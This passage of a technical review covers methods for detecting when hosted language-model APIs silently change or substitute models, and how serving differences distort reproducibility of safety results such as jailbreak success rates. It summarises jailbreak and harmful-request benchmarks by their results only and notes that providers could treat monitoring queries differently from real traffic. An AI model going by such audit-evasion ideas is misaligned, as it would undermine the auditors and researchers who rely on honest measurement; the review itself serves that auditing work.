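The statistic is (0.15 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.225. Token A's probability has fallen from about 82% to 70%, and token B's has risen from 15% to 20%. A permutation test then tests whether random fluctuation could explain a shift this large, which it almost certainly couldn't if the logprobs normally vary by only 0.01.

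To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It contains 58 altered copies of each of five small open-weight models, made by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding random noise. The table compares logprob tracking with Model Equality Testing and 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. Accuracy is the chance that a method gives a higher statistic to an altered copy than to an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5.

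| Method | Accuracy | Cost of hourly tests for a year at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Logprob tracking and the algebra questions have overlapping margins of error for accuracy, so the clear advantage of logprob tracking is its lower cost. Logprob tracking could often detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example, but it had more trouble with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that alters the model much less.

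### Thirty-seven suspected changes

The low cost let Chauvin and colleagues test 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025, for a combined 42.8 years of tracking. At the usual 5% level, about 375,000 hourly tests would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms, so they used a much stricter rule. They compared each 24-hour window with the one before it and reported a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

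| Provider | Endpoints | Years of tracking | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

All but three of the 37 changes affected open-weight models. Two changes to free endpoints also appeared on the paid endpoints for the same models, so there were slightly fewer than 37 separate events.

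OpenAI's 19 endpoints would have had about six changes at the average rate for all providers, but none were found. If changes are independent, that result is also consistent with a true rate as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. One of the two changes at Azure was in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which shows that a closed model's stability can depend on which company hosts it.

With a threshold of 1.0, the audit could find only large shifts. The endpoint in the example above, with a statistic of 0.225, would not have counted, however certain the tester was that its logprobs had moved. The laboratory result about one step of fine-tuning therefore doesn't apply to the audit, and the audit probably missed many small changes.

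The audit also had no record of actual changes to check its 37 suspected ones against. The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier cases in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A shift this far outside an endpoint's normal range is unlikely to be noise, but nobody outside these companies knows whether a given shift came from new weights or a software upgrade.

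Logprob tracking also depends on the provider. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes each check there more expensive. OpenAI's own API did not add this requirement. Because the method uses only the first token, it could also miss a change that affects only the length of an answer.

### B3IT and prompts on the border

Most endpoints don't return logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a method that uses only the output text and is about as sensitive as tests that use logprobs. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely first token.

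Suppose "Sure" and "Sorry" have exactly equal logits, and a small update raises the logit of "Sure" by 0.01. The effect depends on the temperature:

| Temperature | Probability of "Sure" before | Probability of "Sure" after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.2% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73.1% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% |

At temperature 1, a tester would need well over 100,000 answers to detect the update reliably. Near temperature zero, a handful would be enough, because the update changes an even mix of two words into the same word every time. If "Sure" had already been clearly the more likely word, the same update would have had no visible effect at low temperature.

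Rounding makes exact ties between top tokens fairly common, though they would otherwise almost never happen, and changes in batch size can change which token ranks first in a near-tie. B3IT therefore benefits from the numerical noise that makes experiments hard to repeat. To find border inputs, the tester sends many short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps any whose first token varies. The tester then samples each of these prompts 50 times to record its normal mix of answers.

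B3IT's later checks sample each of five border inputs three times and average the difference in token frequencies over all five. With only one prompt, a model that still chose evenly between two tokens would return the same token in all three samples a quarter of the time, and its output distribution would wrongly appear to have changed.

On an expanded TinyChange benchmark with nine models, B3IT reached an accuracy of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. A version of Model Equality Testing adapted to temperature zero reached 0.88 at $67 a year.

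The researchers searched 131 commercial endpoints at 34 providers and found at least one border input on 78% of them. The method failed on the gpt-oss models at Amazon Bedrock because the service hides their reasoning, so the tester never sees the first token. In an earlier round, they monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average difference stayed below a threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. They found such changes on eight endpoints.

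Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has twice as many parameters. The team also suggests that changes to DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud might have the same explanation, since Together AI had redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on January 23. This is only a guess based on a different company's changelog.

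Eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob audit. The difference doesn't show that endpoints became less stable, because B3IT selected cheap endpoints, covered only a few weeks and used a different threshold.

### Partial substitution and honest differences

A dishonest provider could save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes the resulting mix as

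$$Q_\epsilon = (1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon R$$

where $P$ is the advertised model, $R$ is the substitute and $\epsilon$ is the share of requests that the substitute answers. Partial substitution is especially hard to detect with MMD, which is a squared distance. The distance between $P$ and the mix is $\epsilon^2$ times the distance between $P$ and $R$, so at a substitution rate of 10% the signal is only 1% as strong as with full replacement.

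Honest hosts also differ because they choose their own temperature, penalties and default system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, argues that an audit should compare an endpoint with a range of legitimate configurations, not a single reference. It ran the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 configurations and set each test's alarm threshold high enough to accept all of them. At these thresholds, neither Model Equality Testing nor the rank test ever detected 10% substitution with 200 requests.

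API-TAIL's test assumes that a legitimate setting makes all of an endpoint's answers somewhat more or less predictable, while a substitute model produces a few very odd answers. The tester scores each answer by how improbable it is under the claimed model, then finds the temperature that best centres the scores across the batch. This removes most of the effect of the host's settings. The test then counts the answers whose scores are still more than three standard deviations above the value expected under the claimed model.

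At each of 26 endpoints considered honest, the test raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. With 200 requests, it detected substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings when 10% of answers were substituted. Detection could still depend heavily on the substitute's host. When Qwen3.6-27B replaced 10% of the answers from Qwen3.8-27B under ordinary user settings, the test detected this 69% of the time if the substitute's answers came from one provider, but never if they came from the developer's own platform.

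The range of set-ups a test accepts also determines which endpoints count as honest. API-TAIL accepts repetition and presence penalties because real hosts use them, and without them the test would have flagged the model developer's own endpoint. This makes sense in a search for fraud but less so for reproducing a benchmark, since a repetition penalty can lower a maths score, as it did on Ollama. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* goes further and excludes changes to temperature or reasoning effort from its audit, on the ground that they bring a gateway no extra profit. An endpoint could pass either audit and still give a safety researcher a different refusal rate from the one in the original paper.

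### Audits of resellers

Auditors have another reason for suspicion when a reseller stands between the user and the company that runs the model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which claim to offer access to official models. It applied Model Equality Testing to three of these services as a second check on its main identification method. Answers under the name DeepSeek-Chat differed from the official model's in nearly every comparison. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 at one service also failed the test on both maths and science questions. The tests included two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so a fake model could directly distort a safety result.

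*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is one of two newer methods that compare a reseller with the official endpoint without needing weights or logprobs. It uses questions about obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where models often make distinctive mistakes and repeat them reliably. The method detected all 155 substitutions in a controlled test and flagged 7 of 28 endpoints across six platforms. Even with GPT-6 Astra, an audit costs about $0.67 once the tester has recorded the official model's answers.

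None of Fang and colleagues' 16 control tests, which compared an endpoint with its own reference, produced a false alarm. With so few tests, though, the result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 17%, which would produce about five false alarms among 28 endpoints. The seven flagged endpoints are worth a closer look, but some of them may be serving the expected model.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a model to pick from a fixed list of letters, numbers or colours. Models have strong preferences when they choose "at random", and these differ between models, so the frequencies of the answers help identify the model. An audit uses five questions and 250 requests, at an estimated cost of $0.003 to $0.048 for the four models with cost estimates. The method had high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models.

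Miao and colleagues also changed the system prompt or sampling settings while keeping the model the same. For some models, even minor changes made the test reject the endpoint. They conclude that their test alone can't determine whether a discrepancy comes from a substitute model, an added search tool or another change in how the reseller serves the model.

### What a positive result means

A rejection in any of these tests is evidence that two sets of outputs differ, but it does not identify the cause, which may be new weights, a different chat template, a lower temperature or a missing space. To narrow down the cause, users need further evidence, such as a changelog, a changed version name, or a local experiment that reproduces the difference. *DiFR* describes a more direct approach that compares individual tokens from two runs with the same random seed, but the tester must know how the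 provider draws its tokens.

The strength of the evidence is also a poor guide to the size of the change in behaviour. Logprob tracking can detect, with near certainty, a shift that no user would notice. Its statistic gives every returned token equal weight, so a token whose probability rises from 0.001% to 0.003% counts as much as one that rises from 20% to 60%. Gao and colleagues found that differences in MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps between endpoints on a programming test. Nobody has published a similar comparison between these statistics and refusal rates, so a researcher whose test detects a change during a safety study has to rerun the safety questions to learn whether the result still holds.

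A rejection doesn't prove bad faith. Together AI replaced Mistral-7B with another model and said so in its changelog. The Hugging Face endpoint that dropped a space otherwise served text close to the reference. Without allowances for penalties, API-TAIL would have rejected a model served by its own developer. To show deception, an auditor would also need evidence of what the provider had promised and what it knew.

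*Real Money, Fake Models* warns that finding no difference doesn't certify an endpoint, because the result applies only to the prompts and sample size used. A test based on Wikipedia could miss a filter that reacts only to questions about weapons, and a test of 250 answers could easily miss a fault that affects 0.8% of requests. A provider could also recognise monitoring queries and treat them differently from ordinary traffic.

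For a study that runs over several weeks, the most practical approach is to run logprob tracking or B3IT every hour for a few cents, save the version name with each answer, and repeat a sample of the more expensive safety questions whenever the results suggest that the model has changed. If the refusal rate has changed too, the researcher should not average answers from before that point with answers from after it.

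## Checks run by model makers, marketplaces and providers

A statistical test can show that an endpoint differs from the reference, but not why. Companies that train, resell or host open-weight models can find and fix the cause more easily than users can. Several now publish their own checks, mostly built from tasks likely to expose particular faults.

### Replaying tool calls

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, built one of the first such checks. The company explains in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across providers and that users had no easy way to check for this. Its K2 Vendor Verifier sends a provider saved conversations, each with a list of tools the model may call, and compares the replies with those that Moonshot's own API gave to the same conversations.

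The main score, called trigger similarity, measures how well the provider and Moonshot agree on when to call a tool:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of conversations in which both the provider and Moonshot called a tool, $FP$ is the number in which only the provider did, and $FN$ is the number in which only Moonshot did. A separate score, schema accuracy, is the share of the provider's calls whose arguments fit the tool's declared format.

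vLLM's run with its template faults fixed shows why both scores are necessary. The published percentages imply that vLLM and Moonshot both called a tool in about 1,086 conversations, vLLM alone did in 239, and Moonshot alone did in 188, which gives a trigger similarity of 0.836. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version of the test for a general evaluation toolkit, lists Moonshot's rough threshold for acceptance as 0.73. Moonshot set that threshold for a later model, Kimi K2 Thinking, but vLLM would have passed it even though 24% of its tool calls were invalid.

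A threshold well below 1 makes sense because a model that samples its answers won't always respond the same way to the same prompt. Trigger similarity also measures agreement with Moonshot's API rather than correctness. If that API searched the web for a question the model could answer without searching, a provider whose copy answered directly would get a lower score.

### Six checks for a Kimi endpoint

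Moonshot released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, in April 2026 alongside its K2.6 model. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, users had been reporting odd benchmark scores since the release of K2 Thinking, and wrong sampling settings caused many of them. Moonshot then fixed the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 on its own API whenever the model reasons before answering, and began checking that users sent the model's earlier reasoning back with each new message. But it still found a large gap between scores from its own API and from other providers on one benchmark, and further testing showed that such gaps were widespread.

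| Check | What it involves | What it should expose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Requests with permitted and forbidden settings | Sampling settings that the provider fails to enforce |
| OCRBench | A five-minute test of reading text in images | A broken image pipeline |
| MMMU Pro | Questions about many kinds of image | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Competition maths with very long answers | Key-value cache bugs and quantization losses that short tests hide |
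| K2VV ToolCall | The replayed conversations described above | Badly timed or malformed tool calls |
| SWE-bench | Complete programming tasks | Failures when the model works as an agent |

Moonshot published its own API's scores as a target: 91.0 on OCRBench, 78.8 on MMMU Pro and 98.4 on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 runs with up to 98,304 tokens per answer. The evaluation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs each, which a hosting company can afford but most users can't. Outsiders can't run the programming test because Moonshot left it out of the public release. Moonshot also promised a public leaderboard and gives providers early access to test models so they can find faults before customers do.

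The pre-verification step costs much less to run. In EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, each request only asks the model to say "OK". The requests test temperature, top-p, two penalties on repetition and the number of replies. A compliant endpoint accepts the default value of each setting and returns an error for any other value.

This rule prevents two compliant providers from sampling differently, which would help anyone comparing refusal rates. It also stops researchers from using temperature zero, but they get an error message, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 accepts the same request and ignores the setting.

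### The maker's interest and the providers' replies

Moonshot sells access to Kimi, so it measures other providers against a product that competes with theirs. The newsletter that announced the K2 Thinking test also promoted Moonshot's API, citing an outside evaluation by Andon Labs as evidence of "a major performance boost" in tool calling. This is a reason to prefer results that others have reproduced, though it doesn't make the test wrong. vLLM's developer ran the test independently and found real faults, two of which Moonshot fixed by editing its own published files.

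Fireworks AI, a provider, accepts most of the test but not the locked settings. In Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap*, it says that it matched Moonshot's API across the suite for the earlier Kimi K2.5. Fireworks applies Moonshot's recommended settings by default but lets users override them, because developers expect that freedom. Under a strict reading of the pre-verification rule, its endpoint would fail however well it ran the model at the defaults. The claim of a match comes from a company with a product to sell, but its list of faults is informative:

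- Under load, about 1% of requests that needed a tool ended while the model was still reasoning, before it called anything. Fireworks now blocks the end marker during reasoning, much as Moonshot's API does.
- Some software sent an empty field in place of the model's earlier reasoning, and the template wrote the word "none" into the prompt.
- On launch day, an overloaded gateway returned empty replies marked as successful, so users' programs didn't retry them.

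A safety test that counts any reply without harmful content as safe would give the gateway fault a perfect score.

*Moonshot vs Fireworks for Kimi K3 frontend agents* (Wang, 2026) is an independent comparison of the two companies, in which an agent recreated 20 web page designs three times through each provider, with the temperature fixed at 1. On a 0-to-1 scale of visual similarity, the average scores differed by 0.004, with a 95% interval from 0.058 in Fireworks' favour to 0.054 in Moonshot's. As Wang notes, this doesn't prove that the endpoints are equivalent. The measure is also too coarse to detect small layout errors, and the model names don't show which revision or precision each company served.

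Other developers publish similar tests. By August 2025, OpenAI had added a compatibility test to its gpt-oss repository, partly to check that providers handle tool-calling templates correctly. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, publishes a verifier for its M2 models. EvalScope's *MiniMax-Vendor-Verifier* describes a set of 102 prompts that test for specific symptoms, including replies that contain reasoning but no answer, stray Cyrillic letters, and the same short phrase four or more times. One check catches providers that rearrange a tool's parameters. A correct deployment should score 98% on both tool-call measures and never return reasoning alone. With so few prompts, the test can quickly reveal a broken deployment but would probably miss a fault that affects one request in a hundred.

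### One model at fifteen hosts

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compared hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, days after the model's release. Willison reproduced its results on AIME 2025, where each host's score is the median of 32 runs. The table also includes the company's accuracy measure from November 2026, described below.

| Host | AIME, first results (%) | AIME, August 20, 2025 (%) | Accuracy index, November 2026 (% of reference) |
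|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 93.3 | 93.3 | 92 |
| DeepInfra | 93.3 | 93.3 | 98 |
| Fireworks | 93.3 | 93.3 | – |
| Nebius | 93.3 | 93.3 | 102 |
| Novita | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93 |
| Together AI | 93.3 | 93.3 | 81 |
| Parasail | 90.0 | 90.0 | 97 |
| Groq | 86.7 | 93.3 | 90 |
| Amazon | 83.3 | 80.0 | 104 |
| Azure | 80.0 | 93.3 | 97 |
| Google Vertex | – | 83.3 | 78 |
| CompactifAI | 36.7 | – | – |

The test has 30 problems, so Amazon's fall from 83.3% to 80.0% equals one problem in a typical run. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which makes its score less surprising, although it had advertised that they kept their original accuracy. Azure had been ignoring the reasoning effort setting, and both Azure and Groq reached the top score within days. In *Provider Variance*, a post for the gateway OpenRouter, Clark (2025) reports that the overall spread had narrowed considerably by September.

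Amazon's low maths score had no public explanation at first. Durner reports in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that Amazon also trailed the leading host by 6.3 percentage points on the GPQA science questions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* later found that Amazon wasn't receiving the correct reasoning effort from OpenRouter, so the model performed the same at the low, medium and high settings. That fault could explain a shortfall in tests that go through OpenRouter, but not necessarily in tests that call Amazon directly.

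Epoch, a research organisation, compared hosts of several open-weight models on the same science questions and found differences for every model. Many came from how hosts handled requests rather than how well the model reasoned. Some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty replies, or cut answers off below the output limit they advertised. Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers, so its scores partly measure reliability. Hosts served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models such as Qwen3. OpenRouter paid for the tests on its platform, though Epoch kept editorial control.

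Artificial Analysis (2026) turned its comparison into a regular Endpoint Accuracy Index in August 2026. Instead of treating the developer's API as the standard, it runs the official weights itself and expresses each endpoint's score as a percentage of that reference deployment's. The index gives equal weight to three tests:

- 500 tool-calling tasks, run three times
- 250 very hard academic questions, run ten times
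- 25 questions about long documents, run ten times

Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own scored slightly above it. Scores varied more among hosts of GLM-5.2. The endpoints with the tightest output limits scored half the reference or less on the hard questions, because the limits cut the model off before it had finished reasoning. On gpt-oss-120b, some endpoints scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference. Averaging can hide a fault this large, since an endpoint with that tool-calling score that matched the reference on the other two tests would still score about 86% overall.

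By November 2026, the scores of the 15 hosts in Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* ranged from 78% to 104%. Amazon had risen from near the bottom of the maths comparison to the top of the index, while Together AI had fallen from joint first to second-last. The tests are different, so this doesn't prove that either host's service changed, but it does show that a good result on one test or in one year is a poor reason to trust a host on another test or in another year.

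An endpoint can also match the reference without running the weights at full precision. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* publishes the GPU type, engine version and launch settings for each reference. The references for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro use an 8-bit key-value cache. This follows the index's policy of using recommended settings, but in Xu and colleagues' tests, an 8-bit cache in the same format made one Qwen model lose 7.1% of its refusals. If GLM-5.2 reacted the same way, an endpoint could match the reference and have the same loss of refusals.

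### Routing by measured accuracy

OpenRouter can compare providers on real traffic because it forwards billions of requests a month to them. In August 2025 it began checking whether each tool call was valid JSON, named a tool the user had offered, and matched that tool's format. Clark reports that providers of the same model differed much more in how often and how accurately they called tools than standard benchmarks suggested. He doesn't believe any provider had deliberately reduced quality. OpenRouter planned to share benchmark results with providers privately, remove those outside an acceptable range, and readmit them after they fixed the problem.

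*Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) describes how OpenRouter automated the process in March 2026. For requests that include tools, OpenRouter now ranks providers by speed, tool-call errors and benchmark scores, updates the ranking about every five minutes, and puts outliers last. In the first two days, tool-call error rates fell by 88% for GLM-5 and 80% for GLM-4.7, from roughly 8% to 1%. For gpt-oss-120b, the rate fell from 5.6% to 3.5%. The drop for the GLM models is too large to dismiss, although these are OpenRouter's own figures and cover only two days.

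However, the error rate covers only requests in which the model finished by calling a tool, according to OpenRouter's current documentation, *Auto Exacto*. In vLLM's first run of Kimi K2, it would have counted the 12% of attempted calls that were invalid but missed the more serious fault, about 1,000 expected calls that never happened. OpenRouter does record some replies in which a tool call appears as plain text, but doesn't count them as errors.

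OpenRouter's benchmarks can detect such a fault because one of them requires the model to use an airline's booking tools. OpenRouter moves an endpoint down the ranking if its score falls more than two standard deviations below a baseline, which is the median score of all endpoints in roughly the first 21 days of testing. For a new model, those are the weeks when providers make the most mistakes, according to Oliva. If most providers shared a fault, the baseline would be lower, and if their scores varied widely, the threshold would be more lenient.

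Oliva attributes more of the variation to tool-call parsers than to quantization, which by itself had no measurable effect on tool calling. In one comparison, a provider running a model at 4 bits beat others running it at 8. Clark similarly observed that DeepInfra, the only provider running DeepSeek 3.1 at 4 bits, was quite competitive. But neither Oliva nor Clark measured refusals, and in Kaya's and Kadadekar's experiments some 4-bit copies refused at different rates from the original models, with little change in ordinary quality.

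When researchers test agents through OpenRouter, automatic routing may send consecutive requests to different providers, so a single refusal rate can combine results from several served models. For its own benchmarks, OpenRouter ties each run to one endpoint and turns off fallbacks. Researchers can also select a provider directly, and should do so.

None of these checks, from Moonshot's to OpenRouter's, tests responses to harmful requests, so an endpoint can pass them all and still refuse more or less often than the original. A developer could add such a test with little extra work by replaying a set of harmful and harmless prompts and scoring agreement on refusals the same way as agreement on tool calls.

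### Proofs that a provider can supply

Benchmarks measure an endpoint only while the test is running. If the provider cooperates, an auditor can instead check individual replies from normal use.

| Method | What the provider supplies | What the auditor checks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation fingerprint, as in TOPLOC | A compact record of the largest intermediate numbers behind a reply | Whether the expected weights produce nearly the same numbers | Running the model on each audited reply |
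| Shared random seed, as in *DiFR* | The seed and the method of drawing tokens | Whether a reference deployment would have drawn the same tokens | Running the model on each audited reply |
| Trusted hardware | A statement, signed by the chip, that identifies the loaded software | Whether the signature is valid and the software matches a known version | Special chips and trust in their maker |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A mathematical proof that a calculation used particular weights | The proof alone, without seeing the weights | Far more computing than the reply itself |

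To check an activation fingerprint or tokens sampled with a shared seed, the auditor runs the model over the finished reply. This is faster than generating the reply again because the model can process all the tokens at once. The comparison has to tolerate small differences, since hardware and batch size slightly change the values the model computes. With a shared seed, even an honest provider's tokens will occasionally differ from the reference, but much less often than a different model's.

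Both methods require the auditor to have the weights. Epoch notes that methods for detecting quantization also require a correctly configured local copy, knowledge of the provider's inference engine, and access to settings such as the seed, which not every provider offers.

Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can keep the weights secret, so a developer of closed models could in principle use them too. Trusted hardware runs the model in a protected area of the chip and signs a fingerprint of the software inside. This fingerprint is useful only if someone has inspected the software or can rebuild it from published code. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider first publishes a fingerprint of the weights, then proves for each reply that it used weights with that fingerprint. These proofs usually need whole-number arithmetic, so the provider may have to convert the model first, which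 is itself a form of quantization.

A proof that the right weights ran doesn't show that they received the right input, or that the user received the model's output unchanged. If a host secretly adds a system prompt telling the model to be cautious, the official weights still process it, so a proof about the weights alone remains valid. An auditor can detect the addition by rebuilding the input from the user's own messages and the published template, but not by relying on the host's record of it. If a filter refuses a request before it reaches the model, there is no calculation to prove. Trusted hardware covers templates, prompts and filters only if they are part of the software that the chip identifies.

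This gap can matter even when everyone is honest. When running Kimi K2, vLLM still returned hundreds of invalid tool calls after fixing its template, because some of the safeguards in Moonshot's API are separate from the weights. A host could therefore prove that it ran exactly the published weights and still have this problem.

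## When a comparison of two model families cannot be reproduced

Suppose a paper reports that attacks succeed 6% of the time against model A and 12% against model B, with 300 prompts for each, and concludes that A's developer makes safer models. A few months later, a second team repeats the test under the same two model names. To interpret any difference in the results, both teams need to know roughly how much the way each model is served can change the success rates.

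### How serving variation affects a six-point gap

The usual analysis considers only the luck of which prompts ended up in the test. The standard error of the difference is then

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{300} + \frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{300}} \approx 0.023$$

or 2.3 percentage points. The 6-point gap is about 2.6 standard errors (z = 2.6), and two equally safe models would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time.

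Now suppose that a model's measured rate also varies from one provider to another, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the first team tested each model at a single provider. Independent errors add as squares, so the standard error becomes

$$SE = \sqrt{2.3^2 + 3^2 + 3^2} \approx 4.8 \text{ points}$$

and z falls to about 1.2, well short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The table shows other values. Its last column gives the chance that a repeat with new prompts and new providers would rank B as the safer model, if A's true advantage is 6 points.

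| Serving variation per model (standard deviation) | Standard error of the difference | z | Chance of a reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.3 | 2.6 | 0.5% |
| 1 point | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| 2 points | 3.7 | 1.6 | 5% |
| 3 points | 4.8 | 1.2 | 11% |

The original conclusion stays significant only if the serving variation is below about 1.4 points.

The 3 points are an assumption based on the engine experiment, in which attack success against the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 points over six engines, a standard deviation of about 3.5. But about half of the attacks on that model succeeded, while nearly all attacks on Llama 3.1 8B failed on every engine. A model with a 6% attack success rate probably has few borderline cases too, so 3 points may be too high for it at a competent host. For a host with a bad 4-bit copy or a badly compressed cache, 3 points is far too low, since some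 of these lowered refusal rates by tens of points. Real serving variation therefore probably consists of many small differences and a few very large ones, which do the most damage but are also the easiest to find.

Increasing the number of prompts from 300 to 3,000 per model, with the same 3 points of serving variation, raises z only from 1.2 to 1.4, and adding more prompts would barely raise it further. Testing each model at four unrelated providers with the original 300 prompts would raise z to 1.9.

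A paired analysis, which compares the two models prompt by prompt, can also reduce the sampling error, though not the variation from serving. If every attack that worked on A also worked on B, the sampling error would shrink from 2.3 points to 1.4. Partly for this reason, *The Silent Hyperparameter* recommends that researchers publish the score for each prompt.

### Biases that affect one whole group of models

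Random serving variation affects the two model families independently, so it makes a comparison less certain without favouring either. A bias that affects every model of one kind is worse, because it makes a wrong conclusion look certain.

Suppose a closed model and an open-weight model would each comply with 20% of a set of harmful prompts. The closed model's operator also runs a filter that stops 70% of the harmful answers, while the tester runs the open-weight model without one. The measured compliance rates are then 6% and 20%. With 300 prompts per model, the difference has a z-score of 5.2, which would keep rising with more prompts. Testing more models wouldn't remove the filter's effect from the comparison if every closed model had a filter and every open-weight model lacked one. The result correctly describes what a user of each service can get, but it would be wrong to conclude that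 the closed model's developer trained the safer model.

Engine defaults also bias results, because every test on the same engine shares them. *The Silent Hyperparameter* found that the gaps between engines persisted on a different GPU design. The DeepSeek model's maths scores varied by 17.2 points between engines, compared with 16.6 on the original GPU, and Ollama's score was still the lowest.

### A gap too large for serving variation

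The largest recent comparison of open and closed models on a single safety test is *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026). It tested 72 models on 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or pushing a patient out of bed. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot, and a GPT-5.4 judge decided whether its response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles. The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones.

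Nakao and Takemoto ran the two groups under different conditions, calling the proprietary models through their developers' APIs and running the open-weight models locally with Hugging Face's transformers library. They set the temperature to zero where possible and turned off extended reasoning for all but the Gemini Pro models, where it can't be turned off. Every model received the same system prompt describing the robot and the room, so differences between default system prompts couldn't affect the result.

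A gap of 49 points is more than eleven times the error that 3 points of serving variation per model would add. The more serious possibility is a bias, since only the proprietary models could have had an operator's filters or hidden instructions around them. Two of the study's own results make this an unlikely explanation for most of the gap:

- OpenAI's `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125`, an old proprietary model, had a violation rate of 93.3%. Access through a company's API was evidently not enough to make a model safe, though OpenAI may protect its newer models differently.
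- Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to behave responsibly to the system prompt and the instruction for the 17 worst models. Violations fell by only 5.5 points on average and by 13.0 points at most. A hidden safety prompt of similar strength could not produce a 49-point gap, although models with better safety training might respond to one more strongly.

The choice of models matters more than how they were served. The open-weight group included models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters, and its Llama models all dated from 2024. Among the open-weight models, larger and newer ones had fewer violations, and model family explained almost none of the variation left after accounting for size and release date. Nakao and Takemoto call this suggestive because it covers only four families. Still, the study supports the claim that the proprietary models in its sample were safer. It gives much less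 support to a claim that, for example, Meta's training methods are worse than Alibaba's.

The choice of snapshots also affects the comparison between the proprietary families. Gemini's average violation rate was 28.0% and GPT's was 36.9%. Without the old GPT-3.5 snapshot, GPT's average would be about 32%, which would cut the gap by more than half.

### Close rankings and mixed access routes

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) translated and adapted jailbreak prompts for seven African languages. GPT-4.1 labelled each response as jailbroken, refused or deflected. A deflected response neither helped nor refused, usually because the model misunderstood the request. The table shows some of the attack success rates, averaged over three sets of prompts. The figures for African languages exclude isiXhosa.

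| Model | Type | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight | 4.7% | 10.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Open-weight | 5.4% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Proprietary | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Proprietary | 10.9% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | Open-weight | 11.4% | 18.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | Proprietary | 17.9% | 11.6% |

Sampling error alone could reverse the order of the first three models in English or the half-point gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek 3.2, so neither is meaningful. The 12-point gap between GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 would still be about 2.6 standard errors wide even with 3 points of serving variation per model.

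The results are also a reason not to generalise from the robot study. In English, the six open-weight models in *TukaBench* had a lower average attack success rate (13.4%) than the ten proprietary ones (17.2%). The proprietary group includes GPT-3.5 and three versions of Grok, so much of the difference again comes from which models were selected.

The access routes differed by group here too. Akinode and colleagues used Together AI for all the open-weight models and official APIs for the closed ones. They list those APIs as "OpenAI, Google, and xAI via OpenRouter", so it is unclear whether OpenRouter handled all three companies' models or only xAI's. The list also omits Anthropic, although the results include three Claude models. They used the latest stable version of each model at the time, so readers need the test dates to identify the versions.

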